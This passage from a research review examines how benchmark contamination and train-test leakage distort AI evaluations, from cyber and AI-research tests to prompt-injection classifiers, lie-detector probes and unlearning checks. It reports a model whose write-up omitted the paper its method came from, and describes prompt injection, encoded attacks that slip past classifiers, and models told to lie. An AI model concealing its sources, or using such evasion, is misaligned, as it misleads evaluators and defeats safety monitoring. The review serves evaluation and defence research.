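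The drop from 100% to 39% doesn't measure leakage, because the newer flaws may be harder and some may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules. An inflated benchmark can also hide progress as well as exaggerate it. Astra's score was about 1.3 times Sol's on the old test and more than three times Sol's on the new one. The old test could not show how far ahead Astra was because Astra had already reached the maximum score.

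OpenAI concluded that Astra met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity based on expert-led assessments as well as ExploitBench. In those assessments, Astra used previously unknown flaws to run code in hardened browsers, which it could not have done by recalling published attacks.

### When newer models already know the answer

Many forecasts of very fast AI progress depend on AI systems learning to do AI research themselves. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe how the research group Epoch AI tested this ability. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access, and had to invent a training method that would beat a strong baseline. Epoch then compared the result with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-invented method in which a model learns from its own mistakes.

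GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper in training. Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after Epoch adjusted for Sol's slower method. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models had also repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely, and Epoch excluded the resulting gains.

Before Epoch finished its write-up, newer models came out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score. Its method came from a partial reimplementation of SDPO, and it had searched the starting code for the term "SDPO", but its own write-up did not mention SDPO or any other source. Owen and Bye attribute most of its score to memorization.

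The instructions asked both Sol and Astra to invent a training method, but Astra could largely answer from memory, so the two models did not face the same test. Anyone who saw only the scores could mistakenly conclude that models had become much better at inventing training methods in a few months.

Even so, models that already knew the research idea had trouble carrying it out and did not match the original result. Fable 5.1, which also showed signs of having memorized the paper, tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch gave it the text of the paper.

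This is a single research problem, so it provides little evidence about the overall rate of progress. Owen and Bye describe progress as exceptionally fast. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also report that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. They are harder to measure partly because a test of invention stops working once its answer enters the training data. To compare the next generation of models fairly, Epoch will need a discovery that is in none of their training data.

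## How leakage misleads the studies that measure contamination

Contamination studies estimate how much contamination raises a model's score, usually by comparing contaminated test items with clean ones. If the researchers find exact copies of training items but miss symmetry-equivalent versions, some of the items they label clean have leaked too, and the study underestimates the effect of contamination.

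### Flagged and unflagged items

*How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) traces the usual method of measuring contamination to OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. A developer flags the test items that a word-matching search finds in the training text, then compares accuracy on flagged and unflagged items. Meta used this method to estimate that contamination might have added up to 8 points to Llama 3's score on PIQA and 14 on HellaSwag, two tests of common sense. OpenAI's GPT-4 report concluded that contamination had "very little effect" overall.

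Suppose a model gets 50% of clean items and 70% of contaminated items right, so the true effect of contamination is 20 points. If all of the flagged items and half of the unflagged items are contaminated, the model gets 70% of the flagged items and 60% of the unflagged items right. The developer then measures an effect of 10 points instead of 20, and reports a clean accuracy of 60%, which is 10 points too high.

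More generally, let *f* be the contaminated share of the flagged items and *u* the contaminated share of the unflagged ones:

measured effect = (*f* − *u*) × true effect

False matches therefore shrink the measured effect as well. With *f* = 0.8 and *u* = 0.5, the 20-point effect is measured as 6 points. If the two shares are equal, the measured effect is zero, however large the true one is.

The value of *u* can be near one half if contamination is widespread and the search misses most of it. If 500 of 1,000 test items are contaminated and the search finds 50 of them, 450 of the 950 unflagged items (47%) are contaminated. Word matching caught a similar share, about one in ten, of the CodeForces duplicates that Spiesberger and colleagues found.

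The formula assumes that missed copies help as much as flagged ones. If a reworded copy adds 10 points instead of 20, the unflagged items in the first example average 55% and the measured effect is 15 points. The error can also be larger than the formula predicts. On the MuSR murder mysteries, training on duplicates helped just as much on stories that had no duplicate, so this method would have measured no effect.

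*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) describes using string matching to remove MATH benchmark problems from training data, but warns that people post reworded versions online that are hard to detect. It says any contamination should help all its methods about equally. If so, the comparison between methods would still hold, but the scores themselves could be inflated.

### When removing the contaminated items is not enough

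Finding and removing every leaked item may not recover the score a model would have had without contamination. Suppose a test has 50 easy items and 50 hard ones, and a model that has not seen the test gets 90% of the easy items and 30% of the hard items right, for a score of 60%. If 30 of the hard items leak and the model answers all of them correctly, its score rises to 81%. Removing those 30 items lowers the score only to 73%, because the remaining items are easier on average than the full test.

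Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose keeping such items and estimating how the model would have answered them. For each item, their combined estimator calculates:

P(contaminated) × P(correct without contamination) + (1 − P(contaminated)) × observed result

In the example, this would replace 30 correct answers with an expected 9 and give 60% again. The developer calibrates the first probability by planting some test items in the training data ("spiking") and observing how the model responds to them. About ten planted items are enough for simple methods, but estimating the second probability takes much more data.

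Wei and colleagues tested this on the Hubble models, which come in pairs trained with and without planted test items. They took the answers to clean items from the model trained without planted items, so the simulation excludes any help that a planted item gives on related items. They regard such help as part of generalization and see no need to correct for it. Their method therefore estimates the effect of the copies themselves and would leave gains like those on MuSR in the score.

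### Changing the names and numbers

Researchers can test for contamination without searching the training data by changing the test items and checking whether the score drops. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filled each with new names and numbers 50 times. For 21 of 25 models, the score on the original problems was above the centre of the distribution of scores on the new versions. They suggested that contamination could be one explanation and, more broadly, that the models imitate reasoning steps from their training data.

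A model trained on the original problems can pass a test that changes only their wording and numbers. One GSM8K problem asks how many pages a man writes in a year if he sends a 3-page letter to 2 friends twice a week. A model that has learned to multiply the three numbers together and then by 52 can answer every version of this problem, even if it could not have worked out the method itself. All versions of a template belong to one orbit, so they test only whether the model has learned more than the exact wording and numbers.

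*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) shows how training on reworded test items can escape detection. It measures how much better a model does on the original wording than on a paraphrase, relative to a clean baseline. This gap was 18.7 points for models trained on the test set, about −1 point for models trained only on the legitimate training set, and −9.1 points for models trained on the paraphrased test. An auditor looking for a positive gap would have missed the last group, even though those models had trained on the test's content.

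A drop on the variants does not prove contamination either, because they may be harder. Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that they had kept the numbers close to the original ranges, but *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) found that the numbers in the variants were larger overall. It retested 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change for only eight. For four of those, the change was no longer significant after accounting for the size of the numbers.

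A nonsignificant result does not rule out a drop, since a test with 100 templates can easily miss a small one. But it is also weaker evidence than it seems that 21 of 25 models did better on the original problems. All of them answered the same 100 originals, so if those happened to have easy numbers, most models would do better on them. Długosz and colleagues found only two models for which memorized patterns seemed to be the sole explanation, and for both, the drop disappeared when they reworded the worked examples in the prompt. They tested only older open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters.

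*LPDS* (2026) reuses the GSM-Symbolic templates to vary difficulty while keeping the logic of each problem. It adds more names and objects but keeps the original number ranges. Familiarity with the 100 underlying problems could therefore still help a model.

### Writing new problems

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) avoided the templates by having people write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K. This benchmark, GSM1k, also controls better for difficulty. The team discarded problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K, and people solved slightly more GSM1k problems than GSM8K problems in 15 minutes (4.4 against 4.1 on average).

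Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, with consistent drops in the Phi and Mistral families. Models that assigned higher probability to the GSM8K test text tended to drop more, which suggests that memorization explains part of the difference.

The leading models showed little or no drop, but this does not prove that their training data were clean. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models' developers may have filtered the data more carefully, or that the models may reason well enough to solve new problems despite having seen GSM8K. They lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

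A fair comparison also has to separate contamination from other changes in a model. *CleanScore* (2026) uses a difference in differences, the change in score on exposed items minus the change on unexposed ones. In one GSM8K trial, fine-tuning lowered the model's general performance by 9 points, but the method showed no significant effect on any uncontaminated set. In a trial on ARC, a set of science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI, the deliberate leak failed. The plan required a gain of at least 5 points on the exact wording used in training, but the result was −22. Researchers therefore need to check that a planted leak has worked before using it to judge a detection method.

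### Guessing whether a text was in training

Membership inference is the task of telling from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data (a member). The simplest method measures the model's loss, which is low when the model predicts the text well, and classifies low-loss texts as members. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested five methods on models whose training data are public. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and no method reached 0.6 on any type of text except computer code.

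One reason is that non-members share much of their text with members. The team measured the share of seven-word sequences in each non-member that also occur somewhere in the training data. They then repeated the test using only non-members for which that share was at most 20%. The table gives the AUROC of the loss method on a model with 12 billion parameters.

| Source | Average overlap | All non-members | Low-overlap non-members |
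|---|---|---|---|
| **Wikipedia** | 32.5% | 0.516 | 0.666 |
| **arXiv papers** | 39.3% | 0.527 | 0.787 |
| **PubMed Central papers** | 41.0% | 0.506 | 0.780 |
| **GitHub code** | 76.9% | 0.678 | 0.878 |

Both columns use the same method and model, so the AUROC rises only because the second comparison leaves out the non-members that most resemble the training data. Similarly, the best method's AUROC rose from 0.579 to 0.796 when the non-members were Wikipedia articles written after the model's training data were collected. A researcher who compares an old benchmark with recent text may therefore be detecting when a text was written rather than whether the model trained on it.

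Duan and colleagues also tested the loss method on members with small edits, setting its threshold so that it wrongly flagged 10% of real non-members. When they replaced a single token (a word or part of a word) in each member with a random one, the method flagged none of them. Random tokens make a text look odd, so this is an extreme case. But when they replaced a few tokens with others of similar meaning, the method still flagged only about 2.5% of the edited members, a lower rate than for texts the model had never seen.

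A researcher who sorts test items with such a method would put most reworded items in the clean group, which brings back the problem with flagged and unflagged items. *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024) likewise criticizes most detection methods for assuming that the training data contain the test in its original form.

Membership inference works much better when a model has seen the exact text many times. Wei and colleagues could measure this fairly because the Hubble team randomly chose which test items to plant, so members and non-members came from the same source. On MMLU, the loss method had an AUROC of 0.53 for items planted once, 0.72 for those planted 16 times and 1.00 for those planted at least 64 times.

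Later methods also work when researchers can see only a model's text output. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) gives a model the start of a text and measures how many word sequences its continuations share with the real continuation. Newer OpenAI models, such as GPT-4o, were harder to test this way, which the paper interprets as a sign of better privacy protection. Because the method relies on matching the original words, it would probably also fail to detect that a model had learned a test item from a reworded copy.

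### Testing for a preferred order

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) uses a symmetry to detect contamination. The items of many benchmarks are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change the benchmark. A model that has never seen the benchmark should assign about the same probability to the published order as to a random one. A model that assigns the published order a higher probability has probably trained on the benchmark file.

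The basic test calculates the probability the model assigns to the whole benchmark in the published order and in, say, 100 random orders. For an uncontaminated model, the published order is equivalent to another random order, so it has a 1 in 101 chance of getting the highest probability. A more sensitive version splits the benchmark into 50 blocks, shuffles the items within each block, and checks whether the model consistently assigns a higher probability to a block's published order than to its average shuffle.

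Oren and colleagues planted ten test sets in the training data of a model with 1.4 billion parameters. Their contamination test detected every set planted at least ten times, with *p*-values of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ or less for the block version, but missed all three sets planted once. In a further experiment, detection became reliable at about four copies. They also applied the test to four public models on eight benchmarks and found little evidence of contamination.

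The test can miss contamination in several ways:

- The training data may contain the items in a different order, or scattered across separate documents.
- The copies may be reworded, or the model may have seen each item only once.
- The developer may not reveal the probabilities that the test needs.

Scattering the questions through the training data is enough to defeat the ordering test. Bordt and colleagues inserted questions individually at random positions in their training data. Models that saw each question 144 times got about 96% of them right, but the test would have had no order to detect.

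False alarms occur when the order of a benchmark carries information. If a file lists near-duplicates next to each other, even a clean model may assign the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one, because the first item makes the second more predictable. This breaks the symmetry the test relies on. Oren and colleagues excluded 14 of MMLU's 57 subject files after the test flagged them for models that could not have trained on them.

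*MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the test to multilingual benchmarks and reported contamination in all but one of the models it examined. One of these benchmarks, XQuAD, has several questions about each paragraph. If the file keeps those questions together, a low *p*-value is weak evidence of contamination. A benchmark's creators can prevent this problem by shuffling the items before publishing them, as Oren and colleagues recommend.

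### Planting a known number of copies

Researchers don't need to detect contamination if they train models from scratch on data with a known number of copies of the test questions. Bordt and colleagues planted questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks in the training data and held back others for comparison. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best performance from a fixed amount of compute. The table gives accuracy by the number of copies.

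| Parameters | None | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **124 million** | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| **350 million** | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| **774 million** | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| **1.6 billion** | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

The effect can also disappear with further training. When the smallest model saw all the copies early in training and then trained on five times the usual amount of new data, it did no better on questions it had seen 144 times than on new ones. In OLMo-7B, a larger open model, four copies raised accuracy by 17 points on average, but a modest amount of further training removed 87% of that gain.

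Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, studied MATH, where models write out solutions instead of choosing answers. They trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters with up to 3,162 copies of the test set. Scores stayed near zero with up to 10 copies and rose to almost 100% at around 100 copies. A model needs more repetition to write out a memorized solution than to pick a memorized option, because one wrong step can spoil the whole answer. Adding randomness to word choice reduced some contaminated models' scores by a factor of up to 40.

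The gains vanished when the team reworded the problems or changed their numbers. Even after 316 copies, the models solved practically none of the altered problems, so a benchmark of such variants would have detected the contamination. But without contamination, these models could solve almost no MATH problems anyway, so the result doesn't show whether a more capable model would apply a memorized method to new numbers. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that contamination and real reasoning ability may interact in larger models in ways their experiments cannot reveal.

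### Why the same exposure can matter a lot or hardly at all

*The Contamination Paradox* attributes the conflicting results to a model's capacity and its incentive to memorize. Capacity is the number of parameters. The incentive is how much the model's training loss would fall if it memorized the test. This depends on the dose, which is the share of the training data that is test text.

The MATH test set has about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies have 140 million. That is equivalent to 21% of the training data for the 34-million-parameter model and 2% for the 344-million-parameter one. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, as Llama 3 reportedly was, it would be 0.001%. The number of copies alone is therefore a poor guide to their effect.

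*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) finds the same pattern in the Hubble models. A few copies affected an 8-billion-parameter model more when it was trained on 100 billion tokens than when it was trained on 500 billion, and a 1-billion-parameter model showed large effects only with many copies. The paper advises caution about results for small numbers of copies, because differences in difficulty between the groups of items could produce an effect at least as large as the one measured for four copies.

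These dose experiments cover exact copies of problems, not equivalent versions. Schaeffer and colleagues used altered problems only to test models that had trained on the originals. Bordt and colleagues found near-duplicate questions in every benchmark they used and removed them, because a planted question could otherwise have helped a model answer the held-back ones. *The Contamination Paradox* also defines the dose by the share of benchmark text, which doesn't count reworded versions of the same problem.

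A single copy of a test item makes up a smaller share of the training data as the dataset grows, but the number of equivalent versions of a common problem may grow with the data. Learning the shared method reduces the loss on every version, so training could still strongly favor learning that method even when it barely favors memorizing any one wording. If so, studies of exact copies would underestimate contamination most for the models with the most training data. Researchers could test this by training models without any exact copies and varying only the number of equivalents.

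## Leakage in tests of safety classifiers, internal probes and unlearning

Safety tests also rely on held-out data. Based on a good score, a developer may decide to screen prompts with a classifier, monitor a model through its internal activations, or release a model after trying to remove dangerous knowledge from it. Leakage can raise or lower the scores on these tests.

### Prompt classifiers and new types of attack

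Many applications give a language model text from outside, such as emails and web pages. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in that text, and the model may follow them instead of the developer's. One defence is a separate classifier that reads each prompt first and labels it malicious or harmless.

To test such classifiers, Akhi (2026) created 5,441 synthetic prompts in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*. Most combine one of 12 task descriptions with one of 48 short documents and a harmless or malicious inserted instruction. With a random split of the training pool, the classifier got every test prompt right. On a separate test set that included three types of attack missing from training, it got 75.5% right, compared with the 66.0% it would have scored by calling every prompt malicious.

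In the random split, 70.1% of the test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt. Most prompts open with a task description, and the same descriptions introduce both harmless and malicious prompts, so this overlap does not measure leakage. An attack instruction that appeared in both training and test prompts would be a leak, because the instruction determines the label. The separate test set rules this out, because none of its documents or inserted instructions appear in training.

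Results by type of prompt show how much of the 25-point gap comes from new wording and how much from new types of attack. The table uses a repeat of the experiment, in which the score was 75.3%.

| Test prompts | Number | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacks of types seen in training** | 323 | 100% |
| **New type: disguised by encoding** | 300 | 18.2% |
| **New type: split into pieces** | 180 | 88.1% |
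| **New type: in other languages** | 8 | 75.0% |
| **Harmless prompts** | 418 | about 92% |

Accuracy is about 95% without the new types of attack and eight harmless prompts in other languages. New wording explains about 5 points of the 25-point drop, all from harmless prompts that the classifier flagged, and new types of attack explain the other 20. The perfect score was only slightly too high for familiar attacks, but it did not predict accuracy on disguised ones.

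Akhi then added 24 examples of the two largest missing types to the training set, and accuracy on the relevant test prompts rose from 66.7% to 96.5%. Shared templates, another possible leak, don't explain the gain. The disguised attacks combine only six introductory phrases with five encodings, but accuracy was just as high on attacks that shared none of these with the 24 examples (97.6%) as on attacks that did (97.2%).

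The classifier had still learned a shortcut. It treated encoding itself as a sign of attack because its training data contained no harmless encoded prompts. It correctly passed 92.0% of harmless prompts written in new encodings before the addition, but only 9.3% afterwards. No split of the original dataset could have revealed this, because the test set had no harmless encoded prompts either.

### Holding out whole datasets

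*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combines 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts, about 105,000 prompts in total. The classifier reads a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a prompt. In ordinary cross-validation, prompts from every dataset appear in both the training and test sets. In the stricter test, the classifier is trained on 17 datasets and tested on the remaining one, once for each dataset. The table gives the AUROC for classifiers built on four language models.

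| Language model | Cross-validation | Whole dataset held out | Reported gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| **Gemma-3-27B** | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| **Qwen-3.5-4B** | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| **Qwen-3.5-2B** | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The last gap should be 16.9 going by the two scores beside it.)

The whole gap can't be attributed to duplicates. Fomin reports a 10.5% rate of exact duplicates across datasets, all of them harmless prompts. When one dataset is held out, copies of its prompts remain in the others, so these duplicates make the stricter test easier and narrow the gap. Near-duplicates within a dataset widen it, because cross-validation can split them between training and test folds. The audit of copies across datasets doesn't measure this effect, but repeating the cross-validation with each cluster of near-duplicates kept in a single fold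 would.

A classifier can also do well by recognizing where a prompt comes from. Fomin merged two very similar datasets, which left 17. Six of these contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. A classifier can therefore learn to label anything that looks like a message from the Enron email collection as harmless. A second classifier, trained to identify the source of each prompt, was right 96.6% of the time. The source of a prompt is a cue that does not depend on any single related training item, and it is useless once prompts come from real users.

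On five datasets that mix malicious and harmless prompts, the accuracy gap still averaged 12.5 points, so the cue is not limited to datasets with a single label. Fomin tried to remove the cue, but this did not close the gap. Deleting 14 internal features that depended on particular datasets changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, because other features compensated. Seven attempted fixes changed accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. The fix that lowered accuracy most removed the directions in activation space that best identify the dataset, which suggests that those directions also carry information about whether a prompt is malicious.

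The held-out dataset may also contain an unfamiliar kind of attack, so a classifier could fail the test without having used any shortcut. For example, only one dataset covers attempts to extract a password. Accuracy on it was 99.5% when the classifier had trained on similar prompts from the same source and 79.4% when it had not. Related datasets left in the training data can hide such failures. Holding out both collections of directly harmful requests at once lowered accuracy on them from 71.1% to 44.6%.

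Part of the drop may come from differences in score scale between classifiers. The AUROC of 0.912 pools scores from 17 separately trained classifiers, whose best thresholds vary widely. Pooling can lower the AUROC even if each classifier ranks its own prompts well. The variation in thresholds still matters to a developer who has to set one in advance.

The gap therefore measures how badly the classifier transfers to new sources, with leakage as one possible cause. Even 0.912 poorly predicts performance on any particular source, since accuracy on held-out datasets ranged from 42.8% to 99.6%. For one set of attacks on AI agents, held-out accuracy was 98.9% with Llama-3.1-8B and zero with Qwen-3.5-2B.

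### True and false statements as partners

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to find out what information they contain. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers hope to use probes as lie detectors and often train them on statements known to be true or false.

True/false statements usually come in related groups. "Lima is in Peru" is true and "Lima is in Chile" is false, and adding "not" to each reverses both labels. Swapping the country and adding "not" are both equivariances, and the four sentences form an orbit. If 80% of the sentences go to training at random, about 99.2% of the test sentences have at least one of their three partners there (1 − 0.2³).

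A learner that used the relation between a statement and its false version could get the right answer by flipping the partner's label. A linear probe has no such rule and gives similar scores to similar activations, and the two statements may differ by a single word.

A small calculation shows what can go wrong. Write the activations of a true statement and its false twin as *c* + *d* and *c* − *d*, where *c* is what they share and *d* is half their difference. Suppose only the true one is in training. Fitting it pushes the probe's weights towards *c* + *d*, and those weights give the twin a score of:

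(*c* + *d*) · (*c* − *d*) = |*c*|² − |*d*|²

This is positive whenever the shared part is larger than the difference, so the probe wrongly labels the twin "true". If both statements are in training, their opposite labels push the weights towards (*c* + *d*) − (*c* − *d*) = 2*d*, and the shared part cancels. Separating the pair therefore creates a misleading test item and removes the example that would have trained the probe not to rely on the shared content.

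### A leak that lowers the score

*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) reports leakage in testing a probe meant to detect when a text contradicts information stored in a language model. The probe's training data came from NQ-Swap, which has two versions of each example, one with the original answer in the text and one with a substitute. At one layer of the model, a random split that could separate the two versions gave an accuracy of 0.244, far below chance, while a split that kept them together gave 0.56.

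Leakage lowered scores here because each test row separated from its partner was a near-copy of a training row with the opposite label. A probe that relied on the resemblance therefore gave the wrong answer. In the Hubble experiments, the planted WinoGrande items also lowered scores on their partners.

*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) describes errors in both directions on the same dataset. The data consist of pairs of chatbot replies, one of which a person preferred. One probe read the difference between the two replies' activations, *Δ*. Each pair supplied two rows, *Δ* and −*Δ*, with opposite labels. Because the probe had no constant term, its score for −*Δ* was always the negative of its score for *Δ*, so whenever it fitted a training row, it also got the mirrored test row right.

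The other probe took one reply at a time as input. For 74% of its test replies, the other reply in the pair was in the training set with the opposite label.

| Probe | Random split of rows | Pairs kept together |
|---|---|---|
| **Difference between two replies** | 84.5% | 61.5% |
| **One reply at a time** | 21.75% | 54.9% |

The corrected runs also used different amounts of data, so the changes are only a rough measure of the leak. If the second probe was right on 55% of its clean replies, as in the corrected run, the clean-accuracy formula implies that it was right on only about 10% of the leaked ones.

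The two errors together produced a false finding. The first version of the paper took the 63-point gap as evidence that the model stores preference as a comparison between replies rather than as a property of each reply. The current version withdraws this claim. The corrected probes differ by 0.7 points when ranking the same pairs, which is indistinguishable from zero. A linear probe could not have distinguished the two possibilities anyway, because scoring the difference between two replies gives the same result as scoring each reply and subtracting.

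Building a symmetry into the learner made it more sensitive to leakage, as with the Sudoku network that treats all digits alike. Kirin had cited the first probe's built-in sign reversal as a safeguard.

A leaky split can also mislead researchers who use it to choose which layer of a model to read. A layer that represents each example's content in detail may get a low score because the probe recognizes the twin. Keeping pairs together removes this problem but doesn't guarantee a good choice. When Yen did so, accuracy was higher at layer 20 than at layer 28 (0.88 against 0.82), but on the new task for which the probe was intended, layer 28 had an AUROC of 0.98, against 0.63 for layer 20. The 0.98 needs to be compared with the scores of randomly chosen directions at that layer, 95% of which fell between 0.09 and 0.91 on the same small set of claims.

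### When a probe falls below chance without a leak

Split pairs can push a truth probe below chance, so a below-chance score doesn't necessarily mean that the model is hiding the truth or no longer represents it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) gives another possible explanation. In its experiments, a model sees a secret bit, 0 or 1, and is supposed to report it correctly to an ally and incorrectly to a rival. A probe trained only on conversations with allies can't distinguish the true bit from the answer the model is supposed to give, because the two are always equal. With rivals they are always opposite, so a probe that has learned to track the answer will get the true bit wrong.

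For a model that lied to rivals every time, the probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same rival conversations, so the activations still contained the true bit despite the first probe's near-zero score. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples. Because the prompt stated the bit outright, the result does not show that probes can recover a truth the model has to infer.

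Researchers can check the first explanation by counting the pairs that have one member in the training set and the other in the test set, and the second by looking for another label that matches the truth label throughout the training data.

### How lie-detector studies use pairs and negation

Current studies deliberately use related statements to stop a probe from relying on something other than truth. The probe can't infer the label from the prompt if both true and false answers follow it, or from the word "not" if both true and false statements appear with and without it.

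von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, compared eight earlier probes and a new one. They asked language models factual questions, once as an ordinary assistant and once while playing a character with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. At first, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could score perfectly by recognizing the character's prompt. The team then placed both the true and the false answer after the character's prompt.

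The table gives the AUROC for the new probe and four of the earlier ones on Llama 3.3 70B. In the last column, the true answer breaks a formatting instruction and the false answer follows it.

| What the probe trained on | Own prompts | Same prompt | Truth against compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **True and false statements, with and without "not"** | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| **Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt** | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
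| **True statements after honest or dishonest instructions** | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| **Answers to "Did you lie?" after honest or dishonest instructions** | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| **New probe** | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

When both answers followed the same prompt, scores barely changed for the two probes in the top rows, whose training pairs had also shared a context. Scores fell below chance for the two probes in the next rows, whose training prompts had given away the label.

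Pairs and negation did not remove every cue. All four earlier probes in the table seem to have tracked whether an answer obeyed instructions, which is usually correlated with honesty. The new probe's training data also included questions with an instruction to answer incorrectly, so that the obedient answer was false. As von Klinski and colleagues say, its perfect score on the compliance test is unsurprising because they built the training data to remove that cue. The 0.976 is better evidence because those characters were not in the training data. Other cues probably remain. On another model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three tests for known cues but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

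Testing on different facts from those in training also means that no pair can be divided between training and test data. When both come from the same dataset, *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) uses the scores only to show the best performance one could hope for on that dataset. With an 80/20 split, its probes for deception reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of ten datasets.

Keeping pairs together does not remove cues in the wording. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) examined a version of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, with one true and one false answer to each of 790 questions. They kept both answers in the same fold. A classifier that never saw the questions and used only six features, such as length and the number of negations, still classified 68.9% of the answers correctly. Without the negation count, its accuracy fell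 to 62.5%. True answers often deny a misconception, so negation does help predict truth on this benchmark, but a probe that relies on it has not learned to recognize truth.

### Recovered knowledge that proves nothing

Unlearning methods change a trained model so that it stops giving certain information. The information may be gone from the model's weights (its internal numbers), or it may only have become harder to reach. One way to find out is to retrain the model on some of the removed facts and see whether others come back.

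This test requires facts that the model can't infer from each other. Suppose a developer tries to remove the facts that a liquid boils at 80 °C and that it boils at 353 kelvin. After being retrained on the first fact, the model gives the second. It may have kept the second fact all along or converted the units. The kelvin question is a leaked test item, and here the leak makes the unlearning method look worse than it is.

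Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal in terms of mutual information, *I*, which measures how much one quantity helps in predicting another. If *θ* stands for the original weights, *U* for the unlearning method and *Y* for the answer to a question, the method has removed the answer when:

*I*(*U*(*θ*), *Y*) = 0

Nobody can calculate this for a real language model, so the study estimated it by applying unlearning to a set of facts, retraining the model on four fifths of them and testing it on the rest. The facts were meant to be independent enough that someone who knew all but one, along with everything else in the training data, could not realistically guess the remaining one.

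They used four sets of multiple-choice questions:

- The years of major events in the 20th century.
- Questions from MMLU, grouped into broad subjects with little shared information, so that retraining and testing used different subjects.
- Questions from WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge that could help someone cause serious harm.
- Invented people with random years of birth.

Deeb and Roger had to filter WMDP heavily, and kept only 785 of its 3,260 questions. They removed questions that test a skill, since practice on one helps with the next, and used an embedding model to find questions about the same fact. Most of the discarded questions were false positives because the threshold was strict.

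The invented birthdays allowed a direct check of whether the facts were independent. A model that had never seen these birthdays was trained on four fifths of them and tested on the rest. Its accuracy was 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. That figure is the best from several training settings, which biases it upward, so it is consistent with little or no leakage. This check can't be done with real facts the model already knows, so their independence depends on the choice of questions.

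For the three sets of real facts, every unlearning method failed. After retraining, the models regained at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining. This comparison cancels out any benefit from practising the question format. For the birthdays, one method again failed, but the other two had recovery rates below 35%. A model that only guesses, and is right 25% of the time, would still have a recovery rate of 28% (25/90) if the original model scored 90%.

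### A mistake that reversed a result

An earlier version of the birthday data listed a few names more than once, with different years. With that version, retraining recovered the birthdays after unlearning. After a reviewer asked about duplicate names, Deeb and Roger corrected the dataset, and most of the information no longer came back for two of the methods. It is unclear how a few duplicates had such a large effect, since one year of birth does not reveal the other.

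The correction also raised the question of whether retraining on some random birthdays could revive the others at all. In the discussion under *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, a post about the work, one reader suggested that it can't, because a model memorizes each birthday in isolation. If so, testing with independent facts would make a recovery less likely as well as more convincing. The reply was that the exact years of historical events seem just as isolated, and those did come back. Another possible explanation is that facts learned in a short final round of training are easier to erase.

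Deeb and Roger taught a model random birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half, so the knowledge had to remain in the first half. Unlearning lowered accuracy from 98% to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays raised it to 83%. Retraining can therefore recover isolated facts that unlearning has hidden. It could still miss them if the unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the model, so failing to recover a fact doesn't prove that it was removed.

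### Separating recovery from relearning

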